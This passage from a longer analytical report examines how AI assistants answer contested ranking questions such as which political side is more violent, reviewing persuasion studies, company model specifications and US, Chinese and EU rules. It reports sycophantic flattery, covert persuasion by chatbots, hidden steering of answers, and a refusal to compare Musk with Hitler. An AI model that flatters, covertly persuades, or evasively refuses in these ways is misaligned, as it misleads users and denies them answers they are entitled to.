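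Answering with a question avoids imposing the assistant's own weighting of values on the user, but a hurried user may leave before getting anything useful. Sarah Cen, who worked on a large study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with "a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation shape the rest. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. One user said that its constant invitations to talk prompted reflection, but it was unclear whether such conversations led people to consider new views or only reinforced the ones they had.

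An assistant that lets users decide how much each measure matters can end up flattering them. In CSIS's counts for early 2025, the left carried out more attacks, but attacks from the right killed more people. A user who asks about only one of these measures gets an accurate answer, but may think the assistant has confirmed what they already believed about which side was worse.

Many people would probably choose an assistant that shares their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could pick a chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Political agreement can't be the only reason, since three-quarters of moderates also picked the left-leaning one.

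An assistant can respect a user's weights without flattery by answering on the user's measure and then adding a sentence on whether the other measures agree. That sentence also makes the answer harder to quote misleadingly. It may lose the assistant some goodwill, because participants in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) trusted a chatbot less when it opposed their views, even though it changed their opinions more than the other chatbots did.

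### Verdicts, default weights and hedges

The six-word verdict is the most useful sample answer for someone in a hurry. It doesn't state how deaths and attacks are weighted, but that does little harm for the past decade, because any positive weights give the same ranking. For early 2025, the ranking depends on the weights, yet the same six words would look just as authoritative.

Stating a default weight fixes this, but it can add false precision. If a death counts as much as 20 attacks, the right's total for the decade is 152 + 20 × 112, or 2,392, and the left's is 41 + 20 × 13, or 301, which gives "a factor of about eight". If a death counts the same as an attack, the factor is about five. Readers will remember the "eight", which depends on the chosen weight, although the right's total is higher whatever the weight. A default weight is therefore most useful when the measures conflict and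 the user still wants a single answer.

Assistants often hedge a verdict with phrases such as "I'm not sure". In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated their belief in factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale, read an AI response, and rated their belief again. Plain responses moved beliefs an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. People also moved away from the AI's position more often after a hedged response (22.7% of the time) than after a plain one (17.6%). The AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging probably left some people less accurate than they could have been.

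These hedges expressed doubt about the whole response. "If you count deaths, the right has been more violent" instead states a definite result and the condition under which it holds. The experiment did not test sentences like that, but it suggests that an assistant should state the condition plainly instead of saying the matter is hard to judge. Wu and colleagues also found that responses with more facts, statistics and sources moved beliefs further, which is another reason to include the counts.

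### Presenting each side's case

The two-sided sample presents "its attackers have killed more people" as something some people say, although CSIS and the Cato Institute both found this. That gives someone who doubts the finding a reason to treat it as one side's opinion. This is false balance, even though the two halves of the answer are about the same length and contain nothing false.

The format works better for policy questions like those in the approval study by Stray and colleagues. But they also found that people approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral questions on the same issue, so even a good format may do badly when the user is angry.

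Approval can also come from the wrong people, because a format that treats views equally will naturally appeal to those whose views have the weakest evidence. PsyPost reports a small experiment on a news chatbot that presents several viewpoints. The 23 participants with strong conspiracy beliefs about climate change trusted it more than the 35 without such beliefs did.

Listing figures without a verdict avoids this problem, because a count of 112 deaths to 13 is hard to mistake for an opinion. But when every figure supports the same conclusion, leaving it out can seem evasive, and a reader may suspect that the assistant knows of a reason not to draw it.

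### Whether a slanted assistant changes opinions

The form of an answer matters more if a slanted answer can change what people think. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans for their views on proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, most participants spent three minutes discussing the proposal with a model. Some models had instructions to argue for one side, and others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

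Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), although Aldahoul and colleagues had picked models whose earlier answers on each topic leaned furthest left or right. A model that presented both sides also had no detectable effect.

This is only partly reassuring about a model's default slant. Most Americans have heard plenty of arguments about guns and taxes, but on less familiar subjects a short slanted text can shift attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four health issues. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from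 the middle of the population to the 60th percentile. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* also found a strong effect from slanted answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The effect was weaker among people who already knew about the system. Flattery had a separate, smaller effect.

The longest experiment found very little change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot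 openly argued against their view, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the policy, the two effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Only 60% of the first group saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even if the whole effect came from those people, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned the policy only in passing.

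Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from AI persuasion. They are probably right about subjects that users seldom raise, but someone who asks which side is more violent has already raised the subject. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, people whose chatbot presented it favourably ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it than people whose chatbot was balanced. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101.

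None of these experiments used a ranking question, and most measured support for policies rather than beliefs about facts. Together they suggest that a slanted ranking would most affect the views of people who know little about the subject, and that its effect would depend on whether the assistant argues for the ranking or only mentions it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they had been told it was biased against their party. An assistant that gives unexplained verdicts on disputed questions may come to seem biased, and so have more trouble correcting plain errors later.

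### Combining a verdict with a condition

An assistant doesn't have to use the same form every time. It could state the ranking plainly when every reasonable measure agrees, and otherwise say what the ranking turns on. This applies Sen's partial ordering to conversation. For the period since 2016, the answer might be:

> The right has carried out more attacks and killed more people. From 2016 to mid-2025, CSIS counted 152 right-wing attacks and plots, which killed 112 people, and 41 left-wing ones, which killed 13. These counts leave out most riots, including those of 2020.

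For the first half of 2025, it might be:

> It depends on whether you count incidents or deaths. CSIS recorded five attacks and plots from the left, which killed nobody, and one from the right, which killed two people. With so few cases, reclassifying one attack could change the order.

In each answer, the first sentence gives a hurried reader the main point, and the rest lets a sceptical reader check it.

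The rule has to cover reasonable classifications as well as reasonable weights, because it is also uncertain how to classify cases such as the embassy staff murders. If only the weights were in doubt, the second answer might be too cautious. Most people would probably give deaths enough weight to rank the right as more violent, so the assistant could reasonably give that verdict.

### Who decides what is reasonable

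Deciding which measures are "reasonable" seems to reopen the whole dispute. City Journal, a conservative magazine, complains that the usual statistics exclude the riots of 2020 and attacks on Tesla dealerships, churches and immigration facilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, also counts violence by the government. It reports that 32 people died in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in 2025, and suggests that violence by the agency may be replacing right-wing vigilantism. An assistant will hardly ever be able to give a verdict if it accepts every proposed measure, but if it can reject some, it is deciding the argument itself.

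One way to make that decision less arbitrary is to ask whether people would still use the measure if it hurt their own side. Someone who counts deaths in immigration custody under a Republican president should also count them under a Democratic one, and someone who counts each burnt shop in the 2020 riots should also count each assault at the Capitol. This check rules out measures invented to win a particular argument, but measures of rioting and of government violence could both pass it.

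The other check is whether the measure could change the order if given a plausible weight. Annoyance at a joke online fails this check, but riot damage is harder to dismiss. If left-wing rioters did $1 billion more damage than right-wing ones, that would outweigh the right's 99 additional deaths only for someone who valued a life at less than about $10 million. If the difference were $2 billion, the threshold would be about $20 million. US government agencies value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so by their standard the right would still be worse if the difference were $1 billion, but not if it were $2 billion.

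This is why the sample answer for the decade includes the words "in both attacks and deaths" and mentions the riots. Without those details, the answer would be broader than the counts support.

The best reply to the objection is that the dispute returns in a smaller form. People arguing over who is "more violent" may not know whether they disagree about facts, weights or definitions. If they argue instead over whether to include riot damage, they know exactly what divides them and can still agree about who killed more people.

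### Drugs and threats to society

The combined rule works fairly well for the question of which drug is most harmful. An assistant could say plainly that the American experts ranked fentanyl first, since it stayed first even when harm to users was left out. An answer about Britain should say that alcohol's first place depends on how much weight harm to users gets.

Some of the other forms are more or less useful here than for political violence. Presenting each side's case makes little sense with 20 drugs and no two opposing camps. Default weights are more useful, because the panels published theirs and explained how they chose them. Asking the user is also more useful, because someone deciding what to take at a party needs to know the danger to a single user, while someone writing about health policy may want the harm to the whole country. But the first person could be in danger, so the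 assistant should give the most urgent warning before asking. That danger also means declining could be much worse here than in an argument about politics.

The question of what most threatens a society is harder. There is no agreed list of threats, so even an assistant that gives only figures makes the most important choice when it decides which threats to include. Many of the harms are also in the future. Comparing a war with a pandemic requires estimating the chance of each, and informed people may differ by a factor of ten or more. The rule will therefore rarely settle which threat is greatest.

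An assistant can still settle some smaller comparisons. If politically motivated attackers commit 0.35% of murders, there are about 285 other murders for each one they commit, so ordinary murder is by far the greater threat to life. Someone who worries mainly about the survival of democracy could rank political killings as the greater concern.

For a question this broad, the assistant probably does best to say how it interprets the question, answer briefly, and ask whether the user meant something else. Both of Grok's answers about Western civilisation could have been reasonable in that form. Low fertility is a sensible candidate if the user is asking what will most reduce a population, and misinformation is one if the user is asking what makes it hardest for voters to agree on facts.

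## Company and government rules for neutral answers

An assistant that gives a plain verdict on one ranking question and answers "it depends" to another needs a rule for deciding which questions get a verdict. The largest AI companies publish documents on how their models should handle contested questions, and the US government has issued or proposed its own rules since 2025. Most of these rules treat facts and values separately, so they are hard to apply to questions that involve both.

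### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The main rule on neutrality, "Assume an objective point of view", borrows from Wikipedia's policy. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should simply say that it isn't. If reasonable people disagree, it should describe the significant views fairly without exaggerating those that lack evidence. It should still clearly answer moral questions about obvious human rights violations, such as whether slavery is wrong.

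OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the model shouldn't drift towards the user's politics because of the tone of the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own system messages in products such as ChatGPT.

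Another rule fits ranking questions better. It tells the model to state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, so the model should say, for example, that it is ranking by number of deaths. But thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule as a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority. The model can set aside a guideline without an explicit instruction, so it may not tell a user who seems to be in a hurry what it counted.

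The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also limits how far a developer can hide a choice of measure. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. OpenAI considers it misleading to answer in kilometres without mentioning the conflict. By the same reasoning, if a news site told the model to measure violence only by deaths, the model should tell a user who asks about arson that it counts only deaths. Instructions that the developer marks as confidential are an exception, and a developer with a partisan aim could easily use it.

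Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution rejects false balance, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

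Anthropic's test is useful for ranking questions because it depends on why people disagree. People who disagree about which side killed more Americans in the past decade mostly disagree about facts, and their errors can be corrected with the counts. Disagreement about the first half of 2025 comes partly from values. The test is harder to apply when people disagree about both facts and values, as they usually do when they argue about who is "more violent". The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 also allowed the model to decline to give a one-word answer about a contested issue or person and explain why.

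xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. They are short instructions rather than statements of principle. Versions from the summer of 2025 told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. They also told it to reach its own conclusions instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If a user demanded a particular format for a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and give a non-partisan answer. But telling a model to think independently leaves the weights to its training.

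Under Google's guidelines for the Gemini app, Gemini should offer a range of views on divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. It should also explain when a claim is false, such as the claim that the Moon landings were staged. Google gives the example of a user asking whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better. It wants Gemini to say that people have different views, give relevant information and perhaps ask a follow-up question. This is sensible for a question with no clear answer, but Gemini first has to recognise whether there is one. It failed to do that in 2024, when it said it couldn't tell whether Musk's posts or Hitler had done more harm.

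| Company | Factual question | Value question | Closest rule for a ranking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer plainly | Describe significant views fairly | State assumptions; ask what the user means |
| Anthropic | Answer plainly where evidence is clear | Give balanced information; don't volunteer opinions | Consider whether people disagree about values or evidence |
| xAI | Search widely and substantiate claims | Give an independent, non-partisan answer | Ignore a format that forces a partisan answer |
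| Google | Correct false claims | Offer a range of views | Say that people differ if there is no clear answer |

None of these rules specifies which harms to count or how much each one matters, so the answer to a ranking question may depend on how the model classifies the question. Asked "Has the left or the right been more violent?", a model may give an unqualified verdict for early 2025 if it treats the question as factual, or present two sides even for the past decade if it treats it as a question about values.

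A company can't reasonably be expected to publish a weight for every pair of harms, but it could add a short rule requiring the model to check whether the measures agree before deciding how to answer. OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, which is one reason it publishes its rules for people to criticise. It also says the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a good rule in it isn't evidence that the models answer well.

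### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two principles for them:

1. Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
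2. Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The ban on intentional judgments requires neutrality of aim. A developer who deliberately made a model treat right-wing killings as worse than left-wing ones would break it, but a developer whose model had learned to do the same from its training text might not. The exception for judgments that users can see helps with ranking questions. The answer "The right, if each death counts as much as 20 attacks" contains a value judgment, but the reader can see it and replace it.

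The truth-seeking principle is less suited to these questions because it mentions uncertainty only where information is incomplete or contradictory, not where people weigh the same facts differently. An official who took it literally could demand a single truthful answer to a question that the facts don't settle.

In one example, the order criticises an AI model for saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That criticism doesn't require a partisan standard, because no reasonable weighing of harms makes misgendering one person worse than a nuclear war. But the only ideology the order names as an example of dogma is one the administration opposes. A rule against all ideological manipulation would also cover answers manipulated to favour nationalism, but a company that wants federal contracts will probably worry more about the ideology the order names.

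The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and management, told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts for language models, and had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, technical summaries such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also request more, such as information about system prompts and tests for bias.

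The memorandum relies mostly on documents. This is probably wise, because an official who judged answers against a list of correct ones would have to decide how to weigh different harms. The documents could show an instruction to distrust the media or avoid certain topics. They are unlikely to show how many attacks the model treats as equal to one death, because the developer may not know.

### The FTC's theory of deception

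The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a rule of much wider reach in July 2026. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply to companies that market AI to the public, whether or not they sell to the government. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the proposal argues that hidden ideological steering can be one of them:

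1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on this. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal cites a figure that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
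3. Consumers therefore reasonably expect that a system has no hidden objective that distorts its answers.
4. A company that steers its system towards such an objective without adequate disclosure is likely to mislead them about something that matters to their decisions.

Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company's motive for altering its AI's answers makes no difference. The FTC (2026) says a Colorado law on AI appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. The law can make AI companies liable when their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A company that altered answers to avoid this liability could still be deceiving its users. Errors that come from the limits of the technology, such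 as invented facts, generally would not count as deception.

A company could avoid liability by making clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those that users requested or would expect. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces this FTC requirement. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departed from people's expectations.

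The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final policy statement would only be the FTC's interpretation of the law, and courts could disagree.

### Objections to the FTC's proposal

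The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, objects that companies have no unaltered model to distort. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), EFF and the two groups named in the title argue that a model fresh from its first stage of training is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and that later stages such as preference tuning always involve human choices. Individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but the groups say that calling a model's behaviour as a whole "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

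This objection is strong for ranking questions. If a model gives more weight to deaths than to fires, nobody can say how far its weighting is from the true one. The objection is weaker for some of the conduct that worries the FTC. A company that secretly told its model to leave out left-wing killings would distort its answers even if no neutral model existed, because readers could compare the answers with the record.

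The three groups also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Such a disclaimer would force the company to profess a belief about itself instead of stating a fact. A later commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines that it considered inaccurate.

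Free Press, an advocacy group for media and technology policy, makes a similar case. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) say that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned claims it could verify, such as whether a chatbot could replace a lawyer, but that it has no expertise in deciding which "ideological" statements are true. They also object that the proposal treats correcting bias as distortion. Training data can reflect past discrimination, so a developer who corrects for it may make the system more accurate.

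Whether they are right depends on what the system is supposed to do. Suppose a bank's past records understate how reliably one group repays loans because the bank rejected many good applicants from that group. Correcting for this would improve predictions of who will repay. But if a user asks for the recorded repayment rates of that group and another, an answer that changed the figures to make them equal would be false. The FTC's theory fits the second case much better than the first.

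Some critics of the proposal are not on the political left. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant and that fine print can't correct a misleading impression. But Sayyed points out that people may rely on answers without any particular belief about how the company trained the model. They might expect the model to balance accuracy against safety and tone, as the proposal accepts that many systems do. The proposal's examples of steering all concern left-wing aims, and it exempts some undisclosed limits, such as those for cybersecurity, without explaining why they are less deceptive.

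Sayyed's most important objection here is that the "best output" is not a fact when someone asks for a judgment on a contested historical question. The FTC's own policy on deception generally excludes subjective claims and correctly stated opinions. Sayyed would limit the new theory to what investigators can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* adds that even presenting "objective" information involves editorial choices, since tone affects how readers understand it.

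Sayyed's narrower version would be a good rule. If a company advertised that its assistant counted violence from both sides the same way, but secretly told it to use a stricter standard of evidence for one side, the FTC could prove deception without deciding which side was more violent. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say in public.

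The EFF and its partners would prefer companies to disclose facts, such as the system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Disclosure would have revealed the instructions that changed Grok's answer about political violence in July 2025, but it would do little about weights that come from training.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

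In July 2025, a year before the FTC's proposal, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, treated a ranking as possible consumer deception. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism". According to the letters, three of the six chatbots given the request put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey called the request a "straightforward historical question" and demanded documents on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers.

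Bailey, the attorney general, treated the ranking as a fact. To argue that the answers were wrong, he cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, Trump's Jewish relatives, and military and economic support for Israel. These facts are true, and some people would give them great weight. But they mostly show support for Israel, and people disagree about whether that is a measure of a president's record on antisemitism.

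Other measures give different results. Someone who judged presidents by whom they associated with might rank Trump low for dining in 2022 with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has denied the Holocaust. A count of antisemitic incidents might place Joe Biden's term below Trump's first, since the Anti-Defamation League recorded 2,107 incidents in 2019 and 9,354 in 2024. But much of that increase followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, and the League had also begun to count more expressions of hostility to Israel. A president may also have little influence on the number of incidents. Choosing between these measures means deciding which harms matter most and what a president is responsible for.

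An answer could still have been deceptive if, for example, the chatbot had invented a quotation, or the company had promised neutrality while telling its model to put Trump last. But Trump's position on a list, whether top or bottom, is not enough to prove that the list was deceptive or that it was fair.

It is unclear which answer would have satisfied Bailey. He complained about chatbots that ranked Trump last, but he also sent a letter to Microsoft, whose chatbot was reportedly the only one that refused to give a ranking. Ranking Trump first would presumably have avoided the complaint, but that ranking would also have depended on an unstated choice of measures. The most defensible reply would have been to say that the order depends on whether the user means policy, personal conduct or the number of incidents, and then to give the record on each. A court could hardly call that reply false,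 but it doesn't provide the ranking the user asked for, and Bailey's description of the question as straightforward suggests he wouldn't have accepted it.

### Rules outside the United States

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than be neutral between political values. They ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security or harms the country's image. They also require companies to prevent discrimination and improve the accuracy of their models' answers.

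A 2024 technical standard shows how companies can test compliance. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't comply by having its model avoid politics altogether.

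These rules settle some ranking questions in advance, in effect fixing how much weight some values get and ruling out some answers. If a user asks what most threatens Chinese society, a model can probably name separatism or foreign interference, but naming the Communist Party's hold on power would risk breaking the law, even if the model supported its answer well. The rules make the government's preferred values more explicit than a promise of neutrality would, but terms such as "harms the country's image" are vague enough to leave companies guessing, and users can't choose a different ranking.

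The European Union instead has a voluntary code for companies that build the most capable models. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* reports that companies signing its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have to specify how they intend a model to behave. The specification covers the model's principles, how it ranks them, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. The code doesn't require the principles to be neutral. An instruction to count deaths and ignore arson would belong in the specification, but a preference for counting deaths that the model learned from its training text wouldn't appear there unless the company had looked for it.
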